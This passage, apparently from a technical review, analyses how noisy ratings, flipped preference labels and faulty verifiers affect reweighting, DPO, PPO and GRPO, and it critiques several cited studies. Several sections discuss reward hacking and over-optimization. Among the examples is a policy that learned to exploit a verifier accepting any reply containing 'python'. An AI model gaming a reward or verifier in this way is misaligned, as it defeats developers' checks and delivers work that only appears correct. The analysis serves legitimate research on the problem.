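Chidambaram and colleagues prove two limits on the damage from noisy ratings. They write each observed reward as the true reward plus an error, r̂(y) = r(y) + ξ(y). The errors are independent, average zero, and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The catalogue has |A| items, and each item has one error in a given context.

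The first step finds a limit that all the errors probably respect. One error exceeds t in size with probability at most 2 · exp(−t²/(2σ²)). The probability that any of the |A| errors does so is at most |A| times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

ε = σ · √(2 log(2|A|/δ)),

so with probability at least 1 − δ, no error is larger than ε.

The reweighted policy maximises the average observed reward minus λ times its KL divergence from μ. The logging policy is one of the candidates, and its divergence is zero, so the reweighted policy's average observed reward must be at least as high. Replacing observed with true rewards changes each policy's average by at most ε. The reweighted policy can therefore be worse than the logging policy by at most

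2ε = 2σ · √(2 log(2|A|/δ)).

For the 3,706 films of MovieLens 1M and δ = 0.05, the limit is 9.8σ. A policy can't lose more than four stars on a scale from one to five, so the theorem is informative only if σ is below about 0.41 stars. For the 695,762 items of Amazon Books, the limit is 11.7σ, and σ must be below 0.34. Chidambaram and colleagues correctly emphasise that the limit grows only logarithmically with the size of the catalogue. It is only 20% higher for Amazon Books, which has 188 times as many items, but it is already large for MovieLens.

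The second theorem takes λ into account, for true rewards between 0 and R. An error multiplies an item's weight by exp(ξ/λ), which lies between exp(−ε/λ) and exp(ε/λ). The total of the weights changes by a factor in the same range, so each item's probability changes by a factor between exp(−2ε/λ) and exp(2ε/λ). The changes in probability therefore add up to at most exp(2ε/λ) − 1, and the expected reward changes by at most R times that. Without noise, reweighting can't do worse than the logging policy, because it moves probability from items with lower rewards to items with higher ones. With noise, the loss is therefore at most

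R · (exp(2ε/λ) − 1).

To keep this below a tolerance of τ stars, a developer needs

λ ≥ 2ε / log(1 + τ/R).

Subtracting one star from the MovieLens 1M ratings puts them on a scale from 0 to 4. If their noise has σ = 0.5 and the developer tolerates a loss of half a star, the safe temperature is 41. At that temperature, a five-star row counts only 10% more than a one-star row, so the method hardly differs from plain imitation.

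In the experiments, the best λ was between about 0.5 and 1. By this formula, λ = 1 would be safe only if σ were about 0.012 stars. With σ = 0.5, the theorem's bound on the loss at λ = 1 is 522 stars. This bound is twice as large as necessary, because the proof sums the changes in probability over all items and so counts any probability that moves from one item to another twice. Halving the bound lowers the safe temperature to 22, which is still far above the useful range.

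Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is conservative and recommend choosing λ on validation data. But they treat the drop in performance at small λ as confirmation of the theorem. The bound is too loose to predict where performance should peak, and a small λ also reduces the effective number of rows, which could cause a similar drop even without errors in the ratings. The theorems only limit how much worse the result can be than the logging policy, and neither guarantees an improvement under noise.

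### Noise favours outputs with variable ratings

The theorems assume one fixed error per item, but real logs often contain many ratings of the same film from viewers the model treats alike. Training then averages the weights of those ratings, which isn't the same as using the weight of their average rating.

Suppose each rating is r + η, where η is normal with standard deviation σ and independent for each rating. The average of exp(η/λ) is exp(σ²/(2λ²)), so the expected weight is

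exp(r/λ) · exp(σ²/(2λ²)) = exp( (r + σ²/(2λ)) / λ ).

The noise acts like a bonus of σ²/(2λ) stars. With σ = 1, the bonus is half a star at λ = 1 and a full star at λ = 0.5. If the noise is equally large for every output, the bonus cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and the policy converges to the right solution as the log grows. Otherwise, training favours the outputs with noisier ratings, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct this.

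Ratings on a five-star scale can't be exactly normally distributed, but the same thing happens. Suppose one film always gets four stars, while another gets five stars from half its viewers and two from the rest, for an average of 3.5.

| | Always four stars | Half five, half two |
|---|---|---|
| Average linear weight | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Average weight, λ = 1 | 54.6 | 77.9 |
| Average weight, λ = 0.5 | 2,981 | 11,041 |

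If both films appear equally often in the log, exponential weighting makes the worse film more likely, by a factor of 1.4 at λ = 1 and 3.7 at λ = 0.5. As λ falls further, the method effectively ranks films by how often they get five stars. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) calls exponential objectives of this kind risk-seeking because they emphasise the upper tail of the reward.

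Linear weights don't have this bias. When the noise is redrawn, the average of r + η is r however large the noise is, so the expected linear weight is exactly right, although Chidambaram and colleagues state that linear weighting is not robust to noisy rewards. A single error also changes a linear weight less. Rating a four-star film one star too high multiplies its linear weight by 1.25, but its exponential weight by 2.7 at λ = 1 and 7.4 at λ = 0.5. Exponential weighting lets a developer choose how strongly to follow the ratings. Setting λ to about 4.5 makes it as insensitive to this error as linear weighting, but removes most of the preference for highly rated films.

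Averaging a film's ratings before taking the exponential would remove most of the bias for films with many ratings. But that average is a simple reward model, and it may be inaccurate for films with few ratings.

### Generous raters

Dropping the factor 1/Z from the loss creates another bias. Z depends on the context and is larger for people who give high ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues show that leaving it out weights each context in proportion to Z. A policy that could fit every context separately would still reach the right solution, but a real network shares its parameters between contexts, so it fits the heavily weighted ones best.

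This matters in recommendation because most viewing histories appear only once. A policy that treated every history separately would learn to recommend the one film logged for that history with certainty, whether the viewer gave it one star or five. Ratings affect the result only because the network treats similar histories alike, so training in effect compares ratings from different viewers.

Suppose a network can't distinguish ten viewers who all rated the same two films. One generous viewer gives film A five stars and film B four. Nine strict viewers give A two stars and B three. B has the higher average, 3.1 against 2.3, and nine of the ten viewers prefer it.

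| Probability of film B | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 52% | 23% |
| After subtracting each viewer's average | 68% | 80% |

At λ = 0.5, the generous viewer's five stars outweigh all the other ratings combined. A baseline cancels in the exact solution, as Chidambaram and colleagues say, but not in the loss they minimise.

Estimating Z directly may make results worse. Nair and colleagues tried it on three tasks with a simulated robot hand. The final success rates were 84%, 0% and 0% with the estimate, and 98%, 95% and 54% without it. They had estimated Z from ten sampled actions per state and suspected that errors in the estimate did more harm than leaving it out. They also argue that a flexible policy should tolerate moderate differences in the weights of states. But the differences can be large, as in the example above, where the generous viewer's total weight is 55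 times that of a strict viewer at λ = 0.5.

Subtracting each viewer's average rating is simpler and requires no extra network. But some viewers give high ratings only because the old system served them well, and subtracting their average hides that success.

### Can reweighting hack a reward?

Chidambaram and colleagues write that their method "cannot reward hack". The claim has some basis, because reweighting never scores the policy's own outputs. It therefore avoids the loop in which PPO samples outputs that the learned reward overrates and then makes them more likely.

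Offline reweighting also avoids a weakness of DPO, which can shift probability from both logged outputs in a pair to untested ones. The weighted imitation loss rises whenever a logged output becomes less likely, so moving probability to outputs outside the log can't reduce it.

But over-optimization requires only a fixed error in the reward and enough optimization pressure to exploit it. In the three-film example, film C's mistaken five stars could come from the log instead, perhaps because only its fans rated it. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 would then do the same harm as lowering β did, even without a reward model.

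Signals such as watch time, which Chidambaram and colleagues suggest as a reward, can contain larger biases. If a misleading thumbnail adds one point to a video's score without making the video better, reweighting multiplies the odds of such videos by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 7.4 at λ = 0.5. The policy would favour these videos even if every observed reward accurately recorded what users did.

The claim also doesn't extend to weights that come from a learned score, as in AWAC. If a reward model scores only logged outputs, its errors are probably smaller than on new ones, but the policy still learns from them. Using a reward model to score and reweight new outputs from the policy brings back the loop in which the policy produces outputs the model overrates and is then trained to produce more of them.

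Methods that train on newly generated outputs instead of logged ones can also avoid learned rewards. Hou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion-Based Recommender Systems via Reinforcement Learning with Reward Function Optimization*, let the policy generate new recommendations and reward it when these match items that the user, or similar users, chose. The policy can't exploit a reward network's mistakes, but it also gets no reward for recommending a good item that none of these users has chosen.

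### What the log leaves out

The exact solution never recommends anything to which the logging policy gave zero probability. This protects against untested outputs, but it also excludes any good films that the logging policy could not recommend. A real network may still recommend a film that is missing from the log because it resembles films in the log, but no rating supports that choice. PPO with an accurate reward model could find such a film and learn to recommend it.

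The same limit applies, less severely, to rare films. Suppose a film makes up 0.01% of the log and its true rating is one star higher than that of every alternative. Reweighting raises its probability to 0.027% at λ = 1 and 0.074% at λ = 0.5. The model still almost never picks this film, even though it is the best choice and the ratings are perfect.

Repeating the process can help. Liang and Vlassis argue that small improvements suit recommenders because companies often retrain them on fresh feedback. If each new policy produces the next log, five rounds multiply the film's odds by exp(5/λ), which raises its probability to 1.5% at λ = 1 and 69% at λ = 0.5. Fresh ratings can also correct chance errors from earlier rounds, but a consistent bias compounds. After five rounds at λ = 1, the odds of the videos with misleading thumbnails are 148 times as high. A film that the system never shows gains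 nothing from more rounds unless developers reserve some recommendations for items without ratings.

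## What happens as the share of wrong labels rises

Preference data contain many wrong labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites concerns that the noise exceeds 25% in popular datasets such as Anthropic HH, a collection of human comparisons between chatbot replies. To measure the harm, researchers swap the preferred and rejected outputs in some share of the pairs and train as usual. The damage depends on how many pairs they swap and which ones.

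### Three kinds of wrong label

Random flips reverse each label with the same probability η, regardless of which two outputs are compared. An annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes this kind of error.

Im and Li also define a kind of uncertainty in which annotators prefer w to l with probability sigmoid((r(w) − r(l))/ω). At ω = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward model's loss already accounts for this uncertainty. At ω = 2 the learned gaps between scores are half their correct size, and halving β corrects this exactly. Such errors, including the 33.6% of labels that Aouad and colleagues changed, are most common between outputs of similar quality, where they do little harm.

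Errors can also depend on other features of the example. An annotator might notice a false claim in a short reply but miss it in a long one. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that error rates in real feedback vary from example to example.

### Random flips with unlimited data

Suppose a share p of annotators really prefer output a to output b. After random flips, the share of labels that favour a is

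p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = (1 − 2η)p + η.

When a quarter of the labels are flipped at random (η = 0.25), an output that would have been preferred 90% of the time is preferred 70% of the time. The learned gap between the two outputs' scores shrinks from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The majority of labels still favours the better output as long as η is below one half.

| True gap in reward | 10% flips | 25% flips | 40% flips |
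|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| Largest possible learned gap | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

With unlimited data, random label flips mostly weaken optimization. A policy trained on the resulting scores changes less than it would with clean labels, much as if β were larger.

But large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, which can reverse the order of outputs that annotators rarely compare directly. Suppose replies A, B, C and D are worth 4, 3, 1 and 0 points. Annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D, and 25% of the labels are flipped. The reward model learns that A is 1.05 points above D, B is 0.80 above C, and C is 0.47 above D. This puts B 1.27 points above D, so B scores higher than A, although A is worth one point more.

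*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the order stays the same for a wide class of losses, including the usual one. But the proof in effect assumes that one set of scores can be optimal for every pair at once. In the example, adding a few comparisons of the remaining pairs makes that impossible, and B still ranks ahead.

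### Why limited data turn flips into ranking errors

Suppose five annotators compare the same two outputs, and each prefers the better one with probability 0.9. The majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If label flips lower that probability to 0.7, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. The number of comparisons needed for a given reliability grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of labels flipped. Compared with no flips, 25% flips require about four times as many comparisons, and 40% flips about 25 times as many.

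Most text datasets have only one label for each pair, so a reward model can only average out wrong labels across similar pairs. But a large network can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. Nishimori and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two handwritten digits was larger, using 10,000 labelled pairs and 100 passes over the data. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% with no labels flipped to 73.9% with 20% flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped.

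Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, the error on new pairs stays near zero as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin proportional to √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs. The square root is 0.21 for 100 pairs and 0.03 for 10,000. The margin must also be larger when the two kinds of example are harder to separate. The proof covers a simple task in which the model always chooses between the same two answers. It applies only to early training, before the model has had time to memorise wrong labels.

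When the chance of a wrong label depends on the example, the reward model can learn a wrong preference that no amount of data corrects. Suppose the worse reply flatters the user in 20% of pairs, and annotators choose it in 70% of those but judge all other pairs correctly. Only 14% of all labels are wrong, but the reward model learns to score the flattering reply 0.85 points higher than the better one. If labels were instead flipped at random, most labels for each kind of pair would still be correct even at a 40% error rate.

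Nishimori and colleagues claim that their theory covers one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's replies to GPT-3.5's. But they assume that errors in each direction occur less than half the time. This annotator breaks that assumption by being wrong every time GPT-3.5 wrote the better reply.

### DPO losses that allow for flips

Several variants of DPO try to correct for random flips. With m for the margin and ℓ(m) = −log sigmoid(m) for the usual DPO loss, four of them are

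cDPO: (1 − η) · ℓ(m) + η · ℓ(−m)

rDPO: [(1 − η) · ℓ(m) − η · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2η)

UDPO: −log[(1 − η) · sigmoid(m) + η · sigmoid(−m)]

sigmoid loss: sigmoid(−m).

cDPO treats every label as possibly wrong, but it doesn't undo the flips. Its solution applies the shrinkage a second time, so at η = 0.25 a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.6 instead of 0.7. rDPO does undo them, because its average over flipped and unflipped labels equals the loss on clean labels. UDPO, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, passes the policy's prediction through the flip formula before comparing it with the label.

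Training with the sigmoid loss doesn't require knowing η, the share of flipped labels. Since sigmoid(m) + sigmoid(−m) = 1, the average loss under flips is (1 − 2η) · sigmoid(−m) + η. This is the clean loss multiplied by one constant plus another, so the same policy minimises both. However, the sigmoid loss recovers only the order of the outputs, not the size of the gaps between them.

The losses also differ in how strongly a single pair pushes its margin upward. The table gives this push at η = 0.25 as a multiple of β.

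| | Policy strongly disagrees with label (m = −3) | Policy is neutral (m = 0) | Policy strongly agrees (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| UDPO | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Once a policy is fairly good, many of the labels that strongly conflict with it are wrong. These labels produce the largest gradients in DPO and rDPO but very small ones in UDPO and the sigmoid loss, which are therefore also slow to correct a policy that is confidently wrong. rDPO's gradient, unlike DPO's, does not approach zero as the margin grows.

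Wang and colleagues recommend setting η in UDPO high enough to cover any plausible noise. They prove that this is safe, but they assume that annotators would all prefer the same reply if there were no label noise. Suppose that 73% of annotators prefer one reply, no labels are flipped, and a developer sets η to 0.4. The loss then can't represent a preference stronger than 60%, so training pushes the margin toward infinity when the right value is 1.

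### Flip-rate experiments with DPO

Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic HH, using β = 0.1 for every loss. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's replies with reference replies. Wang and colleagues used a similar model and the helpful part of Anthropic HH, but tuned each baseline's settings. GPT-5 compared their policies' replies with those of the model before DPO. The table shows win rates in percent.

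| | Fixed β: no flips | 20% | 40% | Tuned: no flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | – | – | – |
| UDPO | – | – | – | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

With 40% of labels flipped, DPO lost 4.9 points in one study and 15.6 in the other. cDPO was no better than DPO in either study, as expected from its formula. With β fixed, rDPO made no difference, even though it used the true flip rate. In the tuned comparison, it scored 14.6 points higher than DPO. Tuning is a likely reason for the different results, since rDPO's updates are much stronger than DPO's and it probably needs different settings.

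The flip rates in the table understate the total error, because the original labels already contain mistakes. If 25% of them are wrong at random, flipping 40% of all the labels at random makes 45% wrong. DPO's improvement to the policy was still surprisingly large. However, both studies report only final win rates, so they don't show whether flips made the policies peak earlier or just learn less.

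*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes DPO-PRO, which assumes the least favourable preference probability within a set distance of the recorded one. This discourages confident predictions when annotators are divided. On the UltraFeedback dataset, plain DPO's win rate fell from 43.8% without added noise to 36.2% at a flip rate of 30% and 27.0% at 60%. The middle of three versions of DPO-PRO scored 41.7%, 33.3% and 29.0% at the same noise levels.

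DPO-PRO therefore beat DPO only when most labels were wrong. At η = 0.6, the flip formula turns a preference of 0.9 into 0.42, so any method that learns less from the labels will do better. On a second task, designing rules for which mothers a health programme should call, adding noise often improved the results. DPO-PRO trains directly on the mixed probabilities, so noise makes its targets less extreme without adding wrong labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise may have reduced overfitting to labels that were already unreliable. They too measured only final quality.

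Developers can also clean the data before training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods for doing this before DPO on four datasets. The only method that raised the final gold reward on all four removed a pair when most of six reward models disagreed with its label. On one safety dataset, removing these pairs raised the gold reward from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing their labels cut it to 3.2. When the reward models wrongly disagree with a correct label, removing the pair loses one example, but reversing the label adds an error, and the reward models' mistakes are unlikely to be random.

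### Noise over several rounds of DPO

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested whether errors build up over repeated rounds of DPO. After each round, the policy wrote new replies, a gold reward model ranked them, and the researchers flipped some of the labels. Each round used the previous round's policy as its reference. The table gives win rates, in percent, against the model before DPO.

| Flip rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
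|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Fu and Xue also recorded the gold reward after every round, so their experiment measures over-optimization. With 10% of the labels flipped, the gold reward rose from 0.582 before DPO to 0.613 after the first round and 0.621 after the second, then fell to 0.589 after the third. Meanwhile, the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for preferred and rejected replies kept growing.

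The flips were new in each round, but the policy carried over what it had learned from earlier flips. Changing the reference each round also removed the penalty for moving away from the original model. These runs have no error bars, and the 1.8-point drop in win rate is small. But the win rate on out-of-domain prompts fell more, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

Fu and Xue's remedy is to average the weights of the policies from all rounds so far and use the result as the next round's reference policy. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate to 68.4%. rDPO reached 65.9%, which is further evidence that it can work well.

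### Reward models trained on noisy labels

A reward model trained on noisy labels can make a policy worse even under mild optimization. Wang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 20 replies, which limits the KL divergence to 2.0 nats. For a small Qwen model on Anthropic HH, the chosen replies beat the model's default reply 63.4% of the time with no added label flips, but only 43.9% of the time with 40% of labels flipped. Training the reward model with a corrected loss raised the win rate at 40% flips to 58.2%. Stronger optimization does more harm, and in the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues, 25% wrong labels made over-optimization much easier to produce.

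CleanRM tackles errors whose rate varies between examples. Pan and colleagues took three datasets in which each output has a label of good or bad, and used a reward model's predictions to make some labels more likely to flip than others. They kept 5% of the training data clean. A small network uses the clean examples to estimate two rates for every output: μ, the chance that a good output has a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad output has a good one. For an output labelled good, the corrected loss is

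[(1 − ν) · loss(good) − μ · loss(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν),

and the formula for an output labelled bad swaps the roles of μ and ν. If both rates equal η everywhere, this is the same correction as rDPO's.

The clean examples matter because the error rates can't be estimated from noisy labels alone. If 70% of labels favour an output, people may be divided about it, or they may all like it and 30% of the labels are wrong.

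On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the uncorrected reward model explained 65% of the variation in clean labels. Correcting with a single flip rate for all examples raised this to 69%, and estimating separate rates raised it to 80%. Pan and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO on each reward model. The next table shows the policies' safety scores and includes TrainRef, the strongest of the other methods they tried in this test.

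| Policy | Safety test | Uncorrected | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| | FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| | DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| | FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| | DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

These are large gains, but the comparison includes no policy trained on a fully clean reward model, so we can't tell how much of the harm CleanRM removed. The scores also come only from the end of training, so the better final safety could reflect either less over-optimization or a better reward signal throughout.

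### Noisy verifiers

When problems have checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. Verifiers make mistakes too. If one accepts a share f₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share f₋ of right ones, right answers earn on average

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

more than wrong ones. For random flips J is 1 − 2η, the same factor that shrinks small gaps between learned scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts a sharp change at J = 0: training improves the policy while J is positive, and makes it worse once J is negative. With a KL penalty, a smaller J also lowers the final accuracy, because a reward gap of J with penalty β has the same solution as a full gap with penalty β/J. At 40% flips, this is like making β five times as large.

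In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors, some of which seem to contradict each other. In one, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that such training is not robust to wrong labels. They found that at least 16% of the answers in a dataset of supposedly wrong answer keys were right. They removed those and trained a similar model using the remaining wrong keys, all taken from a model's own mistakes. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when wrong keys made up 10% of the total and by 9.8 points when all the keys were wrong.

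The two results differ less than they seem to. When half the keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang's policies scored a little over three points below the clean policy on MATH-500, about the same loss as with 40% flips. The main dispute is about data in which every key is wrong.

A wrong key also distorts the reward less than flipping it does, because a wrong key accepts only one wrong answer to a question rather than all of them. If wrong answers match a wrong key 20% of the time, J is 0.4 when half the keys are wrong and 0 when half the rewards are flipped.

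The difference between noise that is redrawn each time and errors that stay fixed explains part of the disagreement. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips model real verifiers poorly, because real verifiers usually repeat the same mistake. Their wrong answer keys rewarded the same wrong answer in all three passes over the data, and the model could easily produce that answer. Five proposed improvements to GRPO, including a correction for noisy rewards, did no better than plain GRPO. Real annotation errors also lowered performance. In a sample of 600 database-query problems, 62% had errors, and models trained on the uncorrected sample scored 5 to 12 points lower than those trained on the corrected one.

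But redrawn noise isn't always mild. In Gupta and Joshi's review, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups of replies lowered them by less than 2. GRPO's scaling probably contributes to the difference. If all 16 replies to a question are right, they have equal rewards and GRPO learns nothing from them. Flipping the whole group's rewards changes nothing, but flipping one reply's reward gives that reply an advantage of −3.9. These false signals average out only over many questions. Results also vary by model. One Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was still 0.4.

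Fixed errors do limited damage when each one applies to a single question. The worst errors are the ones a policy can exploit on many questions. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied such errors on a simple task and found that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts their effect well. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, reported by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the verifier accepted any reply containing the word "python". When a trigger word worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it, presumably because correct answers received more reward.

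*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tracked the true reward during training, whereas Zhu and Kang reported final accuracies. Gupta and Joshi also distinguish runs in which the true reward stalls while the verifier's reward rises from runs in which the true reward falls. Only the latter meet the definition of over-optimization. In one such run, by Agrawal and colleagues, the reward came from a learned model built to judge individual reasoning steps, and the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%.

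## PPO, DPO and reweighting compared on the same tasks

Chidambaram and colleagues took HSTU, a recommender already trained to imitate users' choices, and fine-tuned it with PPO, online DPO, linear reweighting or exponential reweighting. Both kinds of reweighting improved it, while PPO and DPO made it much worse on every public dataset. But DPO and relatives of PPO have often worked well in other recommenders and in language models. Much of the difference seems to depend on where the reward comes from.

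### One recommender trained four ways

Each test case hides an item that a user went on to choose, and the policy has to rank it highly. Chidambaram and colleagues counted only cases in which the user gave the item at least 4.5 stars. One of their measures is NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which for a hidden item at rank k equals

1 / log₂(k + 1) if k is at most 10, and 0 otherwise.

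NDCG@10 weights first place at 1, second place at 0.63 and tenth place at 0.29. The table shows the changes in NDCG@10 and in the reward model's average score for the policy's suggestions. The baseline is the imitation model, except on Netflix, where the paper gives only changes relative to linear reweighting.

| Dataset | Measure | PPO | Online DPO | Linear weights | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
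| MovieLens 1M | NDCG@10 | −76.8% | −93.0% | +10.2% | +12.3% |
| | Learned score | +15.8% | −12.8% | −5.5% | −4.5% |
| MovieLens 20M | NDCG@10 | −33.6% | −88.8% | +5.4% | +9.1% |
| | Learned score | +0.4% | +17.7% | +1.4% | +3.3% |
| Amazon Books | NDCG@10 | −71.3% | −97.6% | +6.4% | +8.5% |
| | Learned score | +4.0% | +13.5% | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| Netflix | NDCG@10 | −4.9% | −99.3% | 0 | +106.2% |
| | Learned score | +13.4% | +19.2% | 0 | +17.3% |

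Exponential weights beat linear weights by only 2% to 3.5% on the public datasets. On MovieLens 1M, the policy trained with exponential weights ranked the hidden film in the top ten in 415 of the 1,530 test cases, compared with 399 for linear weights and 368 for imitation. The lead of 16 cases over linear weights is statistically significant only if the two policies had different outcomes in fewer than about 67 cases. The lead of 47 over imitation is much less likely to be due to chance. MovieLens 20M and Amazon Books have 40,667 and 424,271 test cases, so the choice of test cases is less likely to explain the lead there. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the lead could still depend on the random seed.

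On Netflix, exponential weights achieved more than twice the NDCG@10 of linear weights. Without an imitation baseline, it's unclear whether exponential weighting did unusually well or linear weighting did unusually badly. Linear weights depend on where zero falls on the reward scale, so an unsuitable scale could explain the gap. PPO scored only 4.9% below linear weights on this dataset, which doesn't match the catastrophic collapse that Chidambaram and colleagues describe for all four datasets.

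They also varied the temperature λ on the public datasets. All five ranking measures peaked at a λ of about 0.5 to 1.0 and fell on both sides, whether they used the best training epoch or the last one. At a low λ, the policy learns almost entirely from five-star choices. Since the test counts only highly rated choices, the drop at low λ suggests that lower-rated choices still help to predict what users will pick. The paper doesn't report which λ produced its main results, or whether they chose it using separate validation data. If they chose it using the test data, the reported lead over linear weights is slightly too high.

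### Does reward hacking explain the collapse?

Chidambaram and colleagues argue that PPO and DPO exploited the errors of the weak reward model described earlier. They write that the two methods had the highest learned scores on all four datasets, but their tables show this only for Amazon Books. On MovieLens 1M, DPO had the lowest score. PPO scored below both kinds of reweighting on MovieLens 20M and below exponential weighting on Netflix.

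Some of the results fit the definition of over-optimization. PPO on MovieLens 1M, DPO on MovieLens 20M and both methods on Amazon Books gained a lot of learned score while their rankings got much worse. But DPO on MovieLens 1M needs another explanation, because a policy that exploits a reward model's errors should get higher scores. DPO's suggestions scored lower than before training, even though it trained on comparisons that the reward model labeled. PPO on MovieLens 20M lost a third of its NDCG@10 while its learned score rose only 0.4%. Exponential weighting raised the learned score about eight times as much without querying the reward model.

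Poor settings might explain these cases. The paper tests exponential weighting at many temperatures but doesn't report the KL penalty, learning rate or tuning procedure for PPO or DPO. In the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a well-chosen KL penalty turned a large loss into a small gain. PPO and DPO might have done much better with a stronger penalty or earlier stopping.

The methods also differ in whether the ratings are real or predicted, whether the policy trains on logged items or its own suggestions, and whether training lowers the probability of any items. Two more runs would have helped to separate the effects of these differences, one reweighting logged items by the reward model's scores and the other reweighting the policy's own suggestions by the same scores.

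The reward model was a poor guide to ranking quality on Netflix. DPO and exponential weighting had nearly the same learned score, but NDCG@10 fell almost to zero with DPO and doubled with exponential weighting.

The test favours methods that stay close to the log. A policy that recommends ten films a viewer would love gets no credit unless one of them is the film the viewer chose next. Reweighting learns from logged choices and gives the most weight to those rated five stars, which are almost exactly what the test counts. PPO and DPO may move toward good films that are missing from the log, and every such move counts as a mistake. This bias is unlikely to explain a 93% drop, but it means the results don't directly measure how satisfied users would have been.

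### Rewards that check logged choices

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a reward model if a suggestion can be scored by whether it matches the item the user chose next. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained a language model with half a billion parameters this way, using GRPO. For each user, the policy generates the titles of 16 different items. A match earns 1, and wrong items that the policy ranked highly get a small penalty. The table gives NDCG@10 for this method and several others.

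| | Amazon Toys | Amazon Industrial | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.021 |
| Imitation with improved decoding | 0.061 | 0.108 | 0.025 |
| DPO, random items rejected | 0.058 | 0.108 | 0.023 |
| DPO, reference policy's items rejected | 0.060 | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| GRPO from the original language model | 0.076 | 0.126 | 0.021 |
| GRPO from an imitation model | 0.068 | 0.111 | 0.027 |

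DPO beat plain imitation on all three datasets, so it doesn't always collapse in recommendation. These runs used the user's actual choice as the preferred item and had no reward model. But most of DPO's gain may have come from a change in how the models generate titles, because imitation with improved decoding did about as well. GRPO had the best result on each dataset, but no single version of it was best on all three. The version that started from the original language model was best on the Amazon datasets but did no better than plain imitation on Yelp.

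Tan and colleagues then kept the algorithm and data the same and changed only the reward. On Amazon Industrial, NDCG@10 was 0.122 with the plain matching reward, 0.039 when the reward measured how similar a suggestion's title was to the correct title, and 0.041 when the reward was a score from SASRec, a standard recommender. Both of the latter rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. SASRec has an NDCG@10 of 0.081 when it makes the recommendations itself, about twice the score of the policy trained on its scores. This is stronger evidence for Chidambaram and colleagues' explanation than their own comparison, because only the reward changed.

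Matching rewards are flawed in a different way, because they treat every item the user didn't choose as wrong. Chen and colleagues measured the consequences on five datasets. They ranked the full catalogue for each test user and recorded hit@K, the percentage of users whose next item was in the top K. The table shows the results for Amazon Office products, averaged over three training runs.

| | Imitation | GRPO | GRPO with anchor |
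|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 (%) | 11.59 | 12.55 | 12.64 |
| hit@10 | 15.97 | 16.41 | 16.89 |
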